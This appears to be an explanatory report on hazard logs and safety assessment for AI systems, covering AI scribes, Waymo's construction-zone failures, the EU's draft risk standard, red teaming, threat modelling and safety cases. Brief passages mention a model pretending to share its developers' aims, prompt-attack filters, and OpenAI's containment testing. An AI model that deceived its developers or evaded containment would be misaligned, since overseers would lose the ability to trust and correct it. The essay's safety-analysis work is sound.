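England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for the safety of health software. *AI Safety in Dentistry*, a website on clinical software, explains that DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. The manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician responsible for the product's safety case. The safety case includes a hazard log, with ratings of likelihood and severity before and after mitigation.

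According to Essex LMC's *GPCE Guidance on the use of AI enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), a summary for general practitioners (GPs), a practice that wants to use an AI scribe must complete its own DCB0160 documents, including a hazard log, and check that the supplier has completed DCB0129. GPs must correct and sign off every note, and the practice may still be liable for claims that arise from the product.

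Keeping two logs makes sense because the manufacturer knows how often its scribe transcribes a drug name wrongly in tests, but not whether doctors at a particular practice have time to read the drafts. The scribe may also make more mistakes in a noisy emergency department than in a quiet consulting room.

The NHS has published the structure of one hazard log, for a system that does not use AI. Most of its twelve columns resemble those in the Codex table, but the log also has columns for the owner of the residual risk and the current status of the hazard, which the Codex table lacks. The log lists existing and proposed controls in separate columns, so readers can tell which ones protect patients today.

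Few practices have anyone trained to write a hazard log. Wessex LMCs (2023) offered practices templates for pilot projects and a log of known hazards from a national programme. NHS North East London's *AI Scribes for Primary Care* describes a £100 service that collects practices' hazard logs in one place and tells them about additional risks. Pooling logs is promising because one team may find hazards that another misses. When two hospital teams analysed the same antibiotics, they had only 17 of 83 failures in common. But a practice that receives a finished list may stop looking for hazards of its own, such as an AI scribe attributing an interpreter's remark to the patient.

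Some practices may have skipped the process altogether. In June 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service, told providers not to use scribes that don't meet its standards. SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, says any scribe that summarises consultations needs at least Class 1 medical device status, and the provider must assess clinical risk before deploying it. NHS England opened a register of scribe suppliers in January 2026.

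Both standards may change, as NHS England has begun a formal review of them, according to *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (Khozam, 2025). Khozam, a hospital pharmacist, wants clinical teams to control which version of a product they use and to be able to return to an earlier one. A supplier can replace the language model inside a scribe overnight, and the ratings in the log would then describe a product no longer in use.

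### One row for an AI scribe

Completed hazard logs for AI products are hard to find in public. NHS England's guidance page *Microsoft 365 Copilot* mentions a hazard log for the office assistant, which staff may use for administration but not for clinical decisions. NHS England plans to publish example logs for AI scribes during 2026 and 2027.

A test by the British company TORTUS provides some of the evidence that a row in a hazard record would need. It appears in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which covers trials that companies ran with advice from the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator. TORTUS makes an AI scribe with a safeguard called the Shell, which looks for invented content in each draft note and reduces it. The company measured the share of text chunks that went beyond the scribe's intended purpose, such as a diagnosis that the doctor never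 made. The Shell reduced this share from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated consultations and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use.

These are error rates, not risk ratings, so an assessor needs more figures to get from them to harm. The following ones are invented. A note has 20 chunks of text. One in 100 of the faulty chunks contains a false medicine or dose, and the doctor misses 1 in 10 of those. One in 50 of the false entries that remain in the record leads to serious injury. Without the Shell, each consultation has

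P1 = 20 × 0.029 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.00058

and

P1 × P2 = 0.00058 × 1/50 ≈ 12 in a million.

With the Shell, 0.029 becomes 0.013 and the result drops to about 5 in a million. The completed row might look like this, with the NHS log's columns and the US military standard's severity and likelihood scales.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard number and name | 1: False medicine in the record |
| Description | The draft note lists a medicine or dose that the patient does not take |
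| Potential clinical impact | A colleague relies on the note and the patient suffers a serious injury |
| Possible causes | The scribe invents content |
| Existing controls | The doctor reviews every draft |
| Rating before mitigation | 2D, about 12 injuries per million consultations |
| Proposed mitigation | The Shell |
| Rating after mitigation | 2D, about 5 injuries per million consultations |
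| Actions | Measure how many false entries doctors miss |
| Owner of the residual risk | The practice's clinical safety officer |
| Status | Open |

The Shell would prevent more than half of the injuries without changing the rating, because level D is so wide.

The choice of test also affects the risk estimate. The Shell removed 86% of the faulty chunks in the simulation but only 55% in real use. An assessor who had only the simulated result would have expected fewer than 2 injuries per million consultations after mitigation, instead of 5.

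The doctor's check is the least certain part of the calculation. People pay less attention to a machine that is usually right, so doctors may check a better scribe's notes less carefully. If doctors with the Shell missed 1 in 5 false entries instead of 1 in 10, there would be about 10 injuries per million consultations, and most of the benefit would disappear. Ben Jeeves, a chief clinical information officer who warns of scribes that record test results nobody discussed, suggests training users. Training is worthwhile, but the military standard puts it in the weakest group of mitigations, and here it would have to work on every note.

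TORTUS also tested a filter for the box in which doctors can type extra information. The filter is meant to stop instructions that conflict with the scribe's purpose. It worked well in simulations with many deliberate attacks but made little difference in real use, probably because doctors rarely attempt such attacks. In the simulations, the filter also slightly reduced the Shell's gains in accuracy, so mitigations need to be tested together even if each works alone. TORTUS did not see this reduction in real use.

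These results warrant caution, partly because TORTUS ran the tests on its own product and wrote the chapter. The reductions are in content that should not be in the note, but a scribe can also harm a patient by leaving out an allergy. TORTUS self-certified its scribe as a Class I device, and no approved body checks how makers monitor such devices after release. The company admits that finding errors relies largely on users reviewing the notes. If a doctor misses an error, it stays in the patient's record and probably never reaches the hazard log.

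### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. A driverless car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, and ISO 21448 covers that case. For instance, a camera system may be unable to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard calls such a weakness a *functional insufficiency*. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance on the road, such as low sun behind the lorry, that exposes the weakness and starts the dangerous behaviour.

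A carmaker can address the weakness by improving the camera system, or avoid the trigger by keeping the car off the road when the sun is low. The trigger events in the Codex table mostly describe what a user does, and the table has no separate entry for the weakness in the model.

ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers use simulation and test drives to look for unknown hazardous scenarios. When they find a triggering condition, the hazard becomes known, and they then have to redesign the car to deal with it, as they do for hazards they already knew about.

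### Waymo and the construction closures

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, has known since at least May 2026 that construction closures on freeways are a triggering condition for its cars.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo pauses freeway rides because its cars have entered construction zones |
| June | Waymo files a recall report that describes more than a dozen such incidents; freeway rides resume later in the year |
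| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides in every market |

The June recall covered nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Brian Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV concluded that earlier corrective measures had not fixed the problem. In a hazard table, this means that the rating after mitigation was too optimistic, since the November incidents served as a test of the mitigation and showed that it had failed.

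The two November incidents had different triggering conditions. In one, workers had closed part of the road. In the other, police were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down. But both may have happened because the cars deal badly with people who temporarily change the rules of a road. An engineer who records each condition in a separate row might teach the cars to recognise more kinds of traffic cone without fixing the underlying weakness. The DMV avoided this mistake by requiring Waymo to show, before the freeways reopen, that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

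Withdrawing from freeways narrows the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are supposed to work. It is a strong mitigation because Waymo can enforce it by removing freeways from the cars' routes. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply. This was the logical response to the hazard because a closure in Phoenix looks much like one in California.

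Excluding freeways doesn't remove the weakness, because Waymo's cars still drive on city streets, which have construction zones too. Collisions there are less severe because speeds are lower, so the exclusion mainly protects against the worst outcomes. Another drawback is that some passengers will drive themselves on the freeway instead.

Waymo had issued two more recalls by 30 November, one of which had no fix yet, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A recall without a fix resembles a hazard record with no mitigation listed. Publishing it is still useful because regulators can then decide whether the cars should keep operating until there is a fix.

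### Injury crashes and near misses

Waymo's crash record looks much better than its record in construction zones. The company calculates that its driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious crashes. Fortune reported in November that the 82% figure is based on more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injuries, so it would not count in these statistics even if they extended to November. A fatal crash would hardly change them either. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, they would have 270 over this distance, and Waymo's cars would have about 49. If one of the cars also drove into a work zone and killed two people, Waymo's total would rise to 50, and the reduction relative to human drivers would fall from about 82% to 81.5%.

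A series of incidents without injuries doesn't prove that a hazard is minor. If 15 cars entered road closures and nobody was hurt, the chance of injury per entry could still be as high as 18%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The DMV therefore had good reason to act before someone was injured.

A list of incidents doesn't show how often the cars handled a closure correctly. Fifteen incursions in 300 closures would be alarming, but 15 in 300,000 might be better than human drivers manage. Waymo could settle this by publishing how many closures its cars have met and comparing their error rate with that of human drivers on the same roads.

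Of the two records, the crash statistics are the better guide for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but a construction worker on Route 101 needs to know what the cars do at a closure, which the statistics don't show.

### The EU's draft standard

The EU's AI Act applies a similar approach to many kinds of product. Its Article 9 requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems, such as tools that select job applicants, to manage risks throughout those systems' lives. *AI Risk Management* (2026), draft standard prEN 18228 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, sets out how providers can do this.

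The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can affect people in one of these ways. The draft excludes risks to the organisation itself, whereas Khlaaf's asset column lists only what the organisation might lose.

Providers have to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as well as the intended purpose. This misuse can be deliberate or accidental, and it includes what may happen when the system interacts with other AI systems. So a provider can't ignore a hazard just because the manual forbids the use that causes it.

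The draft links four concepts in a chain: hazard, risk scenario, hazardous situation and harm. They apply to the job-applicant tool from the discussion of STPA as follows.

| Concept | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool has learned to treat a gap in employment as a bad sign |
| Risk scenario | A woman who took parental leave applies, and the tool ranks her 200th |
| Hazardous situation | Her chance of an interview now depends on a recruiter who reads only the first 30 applications |
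| Harm | She misses the job because of her leave, and possibly suffers unlawful discrimination |

Providers reduce risks in a set order, called a hierarchy of risk control. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article by a German engineering association, describes three steps. Providers first try to make the design inherently safe, for example by building a tool that ignores gaps in employment. They then add protective measures, such as showing recruiters a random sample of low-ranked applications. Last, they give users information and training. A warning in the manual is therefore not enough if the provider could have changed the design. The military standard has a similar order but uses five steps.

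The provider then evaluates the *residual risk* from each hazard and, separately, the *overall residual risk* of the system, because many small risks can add up to a large one. According to VDE, a provider may not put the system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable. If it is acceptable, the provider must document the remaining risks and explain them in the instructions for use.

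### Who decides what is acceptable

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One maker of recruitment software could decide that its tool may wrongly reject 1 in 100 qualified applicants and another could choose 1 in 1,000, and the draft alone would not determine which limit is right.

One argument for this flexibility is that no single number would suit both a recruitment tool and a skin-cancer classifier, and a committee could not feasibly set one for every product. Providers must also take account of the *state of the art*, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice, not the latest research. If most recruitment tools reach 1 in 1,000, a provider would struggle to justify 1 in 100. But good practice takes time to develop, and a new kind of AI may have none to compare with. In that case,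 the company that profits from the product also has the most influence over how much risk the public must accept, an arrangement that Khlaaf and Myers West object to.

VDE points out that ISO 14971 concentrates on physical safety, while providers under the AI Act must also judge when risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination or intrusion into privacy, are acceptable. As with biased code in the Codex table, severity and probability don't show who suffers the harm. Suppose 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women apply for jobs. One tool wrongly rejects 20 men and 20 women, and another wrongly rejects 10 men and 30 women. Both wrongly reject 40 people, so the harm has the same severity and probability, but only the second result suggests discrimination. An assessor would need a separate criterion for the difference between the groups.

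Rights also differ in how far anyone may limit them. EU law allows some interference with privacy if it is necessary and proportionate, but it never allows torture or degrading treatment. A provider therefore can't rate violations of all rights on one scale from minor to catastrophic and then weigh them against benefits to other users. The draft has an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning providers don't have to follow it.

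### When the rules apply

prEN 18228 is not yet a European standard. Members of the standards bodies have been commenting on the draft since its publication in May 2026. Germany's public consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November, as DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows, and the text could still change.

Article 9 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in products such as medical devices a year later. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for amending the AI Act. The amendment, which negotiators agreed on 6 May 2026, postpones Article 9 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

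The amendment also narrows the meaning of *safety component*, a term that helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The component must have a safety function, which the provider determines by stating the system's intended purpose. Software that only improves a machine's efficiency does not qualify. This spares makers of harmless features a lot of paperwork, but the TORTUS trial shows that AI can end up doing things outside its stated purpose. NHS England also warns that language models can gain new functions unintentionally. A regulator who looks only at the stated purpose could miss a system that has started to affect safety.

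### Whether hazard logs reduce harm

None of these records shows that keeping a hazard log reduces harm. The TORTUS figures show that a safeguard reduced errors, but the company might have built it without a log. Waymo documented the danger of construction closures in June, and its cars entered another closure in November. Its record may have prevented other incidents, but we can't determine that from the incidents that happened.

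Research on scribes does not fill the gap. In a review described by Medical Economics (2026), University of Edinburgh researchers screened 1,333 search results and found only 27 relevant articles, 13 of them empirical studies. Most of the research concerned accuracy, paperwork and time saved. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an inquiry, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, which may reveal how scribes contribute to incidents. NHS England (2025) examined how about 650 GP practices in the south-east use AI and whether they follow guidance. Checking compliance is useful, but it does not measure injuries to patients, which can occur even when a practice has a complete log.

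Researchers could directly test whether better hazard logs reduce serious injuries by randomly assigning some practices in England to write their own log and others to work from a pooled log with help from a safety specialist. They can't compare practices with and without a log, because England requires every practice to have one. If better logs halved serious injuries from 10 to 5 per million consultations, the study would need about 4.7 million consultations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

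Counting the false entries that doctors fail to correct would require far fewer consultations than counting injuries. If 1 in 50 such entries leads to an injury, as in the scribe example, there would be 500 uncorrected entries per million consultations in one group and 250 in the other, and about 94,000 consultations per group would be enough to detect the difference. Reviewers would compare the signed notes with recordings, without knowing which kind of log the practice had used. The result would apply to injuries only if the remaining errors were about equally dangerous in both groups, so the reviewers would also have to grade how serious each error was.

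## Comparison with testing, threat modelling, audits and safety cases

A clinic that keeps a hazard log for an AI product will often have other documents about it, such as test results, a security review, a privacy assessment or an auditor's certificate. These serve different purposes, and only some contain the evidence needed for a hazard table. The skin-cancer classifier from Khlaaf's template illustrates what each approach can contribute. It may miss cancers on dark skin because its training data do not properly represent dark skin.

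| Approach | What it examines | What it produces | What it misses | Exchange with a hazard table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A model's answers to a fixed set of cases | Error rates, for example by skin tone | What happens to patients after an error | Supplies figures for likelihood |
| Red teaming | A model, or an organisation under a staged attack | Examples of failures | How often they occur in ordinary use | Supplies hazards and triggers, and tests mitigations |
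| Threat modelling | A system and its possible attackers | Attackers, their aims and their routes in | Harm that nobody intends | Supplies rows for attacks; takes the list of assets |
| Impact assessment | The people affected by a particular use | Affected rights, and measures to protect them | Error rates, unless someone else has measured them | Supplies groups and effects; takes ratings and mitigations |
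| Management standard | An organisation | Duties, procedures and sometimes a certificate | Whether a particular product is safe | Supplies owners and review dates; takes the table as a record |
| Safety case | A system in a stated use | An argument that it is acceptably safe | Hazards that nobody has listed | Takes rows as sub-claims; exposes gaps in their evidence |

### Benchmarks and the shortage of cases

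In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five image classifiers on HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 skin images, only about 5% of which show darker skin. They then tested the classifiers on 165 images from Bogotá. The most accurate, ResNet50, detected 88.6% of the cancers on lighter skin and 78.9% of those on darker skin.

The hazard row needs this kind of figure, but this one comes from very few cases. The published rates imply that the test included 19 cancers on darker skin, of which ResNet50 missed four. The gap between the two groups is not statistically significant, and the true miss rate on darker skin could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. One of the other classifiers found a larger share of the cancers on darker skin than of those on lighter skin.

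ResNet50's *precision*, the share of its cancer warnings that are correct, looks much worse on darker skin, at 48.4% compared with 89.7% on lighter skin. Lower precision means that more of the warnings are false alarms, not that the classifier is more likely to call a cancer benign, as Morales-Forero and colleagues write. Precision also depends on the mix of images, and cancers made up 74% of the images of lighter skin but only 33% of those of darker skin. If cancers had made up 74% of both groups, the same detection rates would have given a precision of about 84% on darker skin. The precision gap is therefore the wrong number for an assessor to enter in a row about missed cancers.

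A benchmark can also show that the row describes the hazard too narrowly. Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, tested four phone apps, including ChatGPT with the older model GPT-4o. Each app examined the same 34 cancers, 17 on the lightest skin and 17 on the darkest. Together the apps recognised the cancer as malignant in 29 of 68 assessments on the lightest skin and 28 of 68 on the darkest, so the main danger is that they miss cancers on both light and dark skin.

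DERM, which NHS clinics already use, does far better. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, cites company data in which DERM detected 97% of cancers. But one study of DERM included nobody with black skin, and in another they made up only 1% of participants. In more recent company data, DERM missed no cancers on brown or black skin, though NICE thinks there is too little data to be sure.

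Collecting more images is slow because these cancers are rare. NICE's figures imply about 720,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in the UK each year, of which 6% are cancer. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses. If the same share applies to cancers found through urgent referrals, fewer than about 220 a year are in people from these groups. A developer who wanted images of 100 of these cancers for a test would need almost half of a year's national total, and could not use the same images for training.

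### Red teaming and stress testing

The term "red team" comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a game in 1812 in which red pieces represented the enemy. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems.

In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. Khlaaf argues that AI developers instead use the term for trying to provoke harmful output from a model and later updating the model. She thinks this should be called boundary testing or stress testing, in which engineers try unusual inputs to find unknown ways a system can fail.

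A stress test of the classifier might use photographs of dark skin taken in yellow light, out of focus or partly covered by hair. Suppose the classifier misses 60 cancers in 400 such photographs. The result would reveal new trigger events for the hazard table, but 60 in 400 would not be the likelihood of a missed cancer in ordinary use, because the testers chose difficult photographs on purpose.

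A red-team exercise in Khlaaf's sense would also test the clinic. With permission from former patients, the team could take photographs of confirmed cancers that the classifier had called benign and slip them into the second doctor's ordinary queue. It would then record how many the doctor caught and how quickly the clinic acted. This tests the mitigation directly, which a stress test of the classifier cannot do.

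Khlaaf's distinction matters in practice because a reader who sees only "red teaming" in the verification column of a hazard table may assume that the company has tested its ability to notice and stop an attack. But "stress testing" isn't a perfect name either, since a tester who changes tactics after each refusal behaves much like an attacker. Some AI companies also run exercises that fit the older meaning of red teaming. OpenAI, for example, continually attacks its own training network, which tests its containment as well as its models.

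Majumdar and colleagues agree that red teaming is usually too narrow, but they would widen the practice instead of renaming it. They want red teams to question a project at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. Before anyone built the classifier, a team could ask whether the clinic needed AI at all or would do better to hire another dermatologist. The team would find hazards that no test of a finished model can reveal. But "red teaming" would then cover almost any critical discussion, and a company could claim to have done it after one meeting.

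*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red teaming as covering a system's whole "harm surface", but acknowledges that the field lacks a coherent theory. Without one, it is hard to know when a team has searched enough. It is easier to check whether the team repeats its red teaming regularly. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends periodic rounds to find out whether an update has introduced a new weakness or damaged an existing safeguard.

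### Threat modelling and security scores

In *threat modelling*, analysts list who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get in. A private clinic that earns money from biopsies might edit photographs so that a skin cancer classifier flags harmless moles. A thief might steal patients' pictures. Someone with access to the training data might change the diagnoses. Analysts who looked only for attackers would leave out hazards that involve none, such as the classifier missing a patient's cancer because it was trained on too few images of dark skin.

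Khlaaf prefers safety methods mainly because safety engineers protect a system's surroundings, while security engineers protect the system itself, often from an attacker. She accepts that a threat can be one kind of hazard and that threat modelling can contribute to a wider safety assessment.

Khlaaf is more critical of security scoring schemes such as DREAD, which rates a weakness for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Analysts commonly rate each from 0 to 10 and take the average. She argues that these schemes measure how serious individual vulnerabilities are, so they are unsuitable for assessing the harms a system causes or the threats that arise from its design.

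With invented scores, the classifier shows what goes wrong. A missed cancer might get 9 for damage, 8 for reproducibility, 1 for exploitability because there is no attacker, 2 for affected users and 2 for discoverability because the error is hard to notice:

(9 + 8 + 1 + 2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 4.4.

If the error were easy to notice, discoverability might be 9 and the total 5.8. Raising the score for easy discovery makes sense for a security flaw, since attackers are more likely to exploit one they can easily find. For a missed cancer, the score should fall instead, because an error that doctors notice quickly does less harm. FMEA suits this case better because it gives a higher score to faults that are hard to detect.

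Khlaaf also criticizes security scores as subjective. This is a weaker argument for her template, because the likelihood rating in her own classifier row is not based on data.

### Attackers who adapt

Security specialists reasonably object that a likelihood rating such as "C" in a hazard table implies that the cause of harm occurs at a fixed rate, whereas an attacker can study the mitigation and change plans.

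*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a race between a defender and an attacker to find a flaw. The defender first decides how much to invest, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Let m be the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and μ the rate of repair. A third quantity, θ, measures how attractive the attack is. It rises with the value of a successful attack and the attacker's skill at searching, and falls with the cost of the search. The probability that the attacker wins the race is

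p = 1 − √(mμ/θ),

or zero once mμ reaches θ, because the attacker then gives up.

Suppose μ is 1 and θ is 16. If m is 1, p is 75%. If the defender raises m to 4, an assessor who assumes the attacker won't respond would estimate that p drops to 43%. In the model, the attacker responds by searching a third harder, so p drops only to 50%. If new tools then cut the cost of searching to a quarter, θ rises to 64 and p returns to 75%, even though the defences haven't changed.

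In the model, better discovery or repair never increases p, but the attacker's effort may rise at first. An increase in attempted attacks after a mitigation therefore doesn't show that the mitigation has failed.

Because attackers adapt, replaying past attacks can also mislead a company about which flaw to repair first. Suppose 90 of its last 100 attacks used flaw A and 10 used flaw B. In a replay of those attacks, repairing A would leave only 10. But if half of the attackers who used A switch to B, 55 remain. In *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), the simulated attacker knows the defender's repair rule before choosing which flaws to exploit, so changing the rule also changes how likely each attack plan is. The simulation uses synthetic data, and its assumption that the attacker is very well informed probably makes adaptation look easier than it is.

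These arguments are convincing for the clinic that edits photographs, since it can try new edits until one works. They do not apply to the original hazard, because tumours don't adapt when a clinic adds a second doctor. A measured likelihood is reasonable for that hazard, provided the assessors remember that the doctor may become less careful. For hazards with an attacker, the row should also state the attacker's assumed skills, costs and possible gain, so that someone can rate the hazard again when any of these changes. A fixed security score needs the same note, so this reply supports threat modelling more than it supports DREAD.

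### Impact assessments

An impact assessment starts with the people a system affects. EU law has two relevant kinds, which *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) compares item by item.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a *data protection impact assessment* for risky uses of personal data, which include large-scale use of health data. The organisation describes what data it uses, why and for how long, and assesses whether it could achieve its purpose less intrusively. For each risk, it records the source, threat, likelihood, severity and effect on people's rights, then chooses safeguards and assesses the residual risk. This risk assessment closely resembles a hazard table. If the organisation has no adequate safeguards against a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority, which can stop the processing.

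Article 27 of the AI Act adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. In it, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system describes how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. The article covers uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. It does not cover a skin-cancer classifier that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, though a clinic could still do the assessment voluntarily.

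An organisation can reuse much of the first assessment in the second where both apply. Pandit and Rintamäki found that the GDPR requires its assessment for 22 of the 25 high-risk uses they examined in the AI Act, and may require it for the other three.

For the classifier, a rights assessment may help most by examining the mitigations more closely. NICE recommends that a health professional review every case in which the patient has black or brown skin. A clinic can't do this reliably without recording skin tone, and the review may delay those patients' results. A rights assessor would ask whether the clinic needs to store that information and whether the delay is fair. The answers might lead to a new row for late results, with the review as its trigger event, but they would not show how many cancers the classifier misses.

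### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Management standards deal with the organisation that makes or uses a system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and check its own work. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage.

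An auditor might ask the classifier's maker who retests it after an update. If the procedure names someone who left the company six months ago, the auditor has found a serious problem that no benchmark would reveal. But the maker could correct the procedure, earn its certificate and still sell a classifier that misses 3 in 10 cancers on dark skin. Khlaaf is therefore right to distinguish audit frameworks from risk assessments.

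Hazard tables need the support of a management standard because their ratings go out of date. The standard can make a named person responsible for repeating the skin-tone test and reassessing the hazard if the results get worse.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems later adopted them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes claims, arguments and evidence as the three basic parts of a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also uses *warrants*, which state what a step in the argument depends on, and *defeaters*, which could invalidate a claim.

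The examples below use the invented figures from the completed classifier row.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | At most 1 in 200 patients with skin cancer on dark skin get late treatment because of a missed diagnosis |
| Argument | The reasoning that connects the claim to smaller claims or to evidence | The classifier misses at most 1 in 10 of these cancers, and the second doctor misses at most 1 in 20 of those |
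| Warrant | What the reasoning depends on | The doctor's rate comes from cancers that the classifier missed |
| Evidence | Facts that readers can trust | Test results by skin tone and records of the doctor's checks |
| Defeater | Something that would undermine the claim | Doctors overlook the same cancers as the classifier |

The defeater in the last row is realistic. DERM's maker told NICE that health professionals are themselves less accurate on the skin of people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. NICE also cites an estimate that professional review would raise detection from 95% to about 98% of cancers, so reviewers would still miss about two in five of the cancers the software misses. A second doctor at the clinic who did no better would leave the hazard at 2B, since a failure rate of one in five was already enough to keep it there.

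Evidence for the second doctor would also be hard to get. To show with 95% confidence that the doctor misses no more than 1 in 20 of the cancers the classifier missed, the clinic would need the doctor to catch 59 out of 59. If the classifier misses 1 in 10, finding those 59 takes about 590 cancers on dark skin, more than the estimated number of UK cases in two and a half years. The clinic could use images from other countries or make a weaker claim, but a hazard table would let it write "2C" without doing either.

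### How hazard rows become sub-claims

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains how a hazard analysis supports a safety case. In its example, the top-level claim is that an advanced AI system does not lead to catastrophe. This claim has one sub-goal for each hazardous event: the model helps people make weapons of mass destruction, or it only pretends to share its developers' aims. Each sub-goal divides into measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each.

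The same method works for the classifier. The top claim is that it is acceptably safe for sorting suspicious moles at this clinic, and each row of the hazard table supplies a sub-claim:

1. The hazard and trigger event state what the clinic must control, such as missed cancers on dark skin.
2. The mitigations become steps in the argument, such as retraining the classifier and adding a second doctor.
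3. The post-mitigation rating becomes part of the claim, because it is what the clinic has to prove.
4. The results of verification become the evidence.

In addition to a complete set of rows, a safety case needs an argument that the clinic has looked hard enough for hazards and that the remaining risks are acceptable together. Uncertainty also accumulates across sub-claims. If a case depends on 20 independent sub-claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 36%. Some sub-claims could be false without endangering a patient, so the case should show which ones could be false without undermining its conclusion.

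The evidence needed also depends on the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes a worked case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, where managers are deciding whether to fund further work. Its conclusion is only that RobotCorp could justify deployment once it has built the controls and gathered the evidence. A hazard table with predicted ratings is enough for the funding decision, but releasing the agent requires measured results.

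Feakins and colleagues think many safety cases for advanced AI begin too late. Developers finish a model, test it and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers, by contrast, rely on safety decisions made throughout design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The classifier's safety case should therefore cover how the developers chose the training images, where the hazard began.

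Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a modern model's abilities only after training, so careful design can't replace later testing. They therefore want software to update the safety case with new test and monitoring results, government assessors to check it, and a registry to keep the approved versions. They illustrate their method with a government system for evaluating tenders.

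Safety cases can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision that managers have already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from the AI researcher Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a good safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, but this describes good practice and doesn't guarantee it. Outsiders could check for this practice by looking for defeaters that led to a change in the product. In OpenAI's safety case before the September 2026 pause, a defeater about gaps in network filtering would have given the company a reason to test its assumption about internet access first.

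### Using the methods together

Most of these methods complement each other because they produce different evidence. A benchmark might show that the classifier misses more cancers on dark skin, and a stress test might trace many of the misses to yellow light. The clinic could then change its lamps, repeat the benchmark and enter the new miss rate in the hazard table. A threat model would add little to the table's row on missed cancers but would be essential for the row on stolen photographs.

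These methods compete when each leads to a separate verdict on whether the clinic may use the classifier. In the Codex scheme, 2B means stop. The same risk might be acceptable in a safety case because the alternative is a long wait for a dermatologist. A data protection authority could forbid the use of the photographs even if the classifier never missed a cancer. One workable rule is to let a serious failure in any assessment block the release, so that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would not make up for a high miss rate. The rule would also require one named person to read all the assessments before approving the release.

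NICE's decision on DERM shows how much the rule for combining evidence can affect the outcome. An appeal panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. NICE then changed its recommendations to allow DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, although data on dark skin were still limited. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and kept its recommendations, including the second check for patients with black or brown skin.
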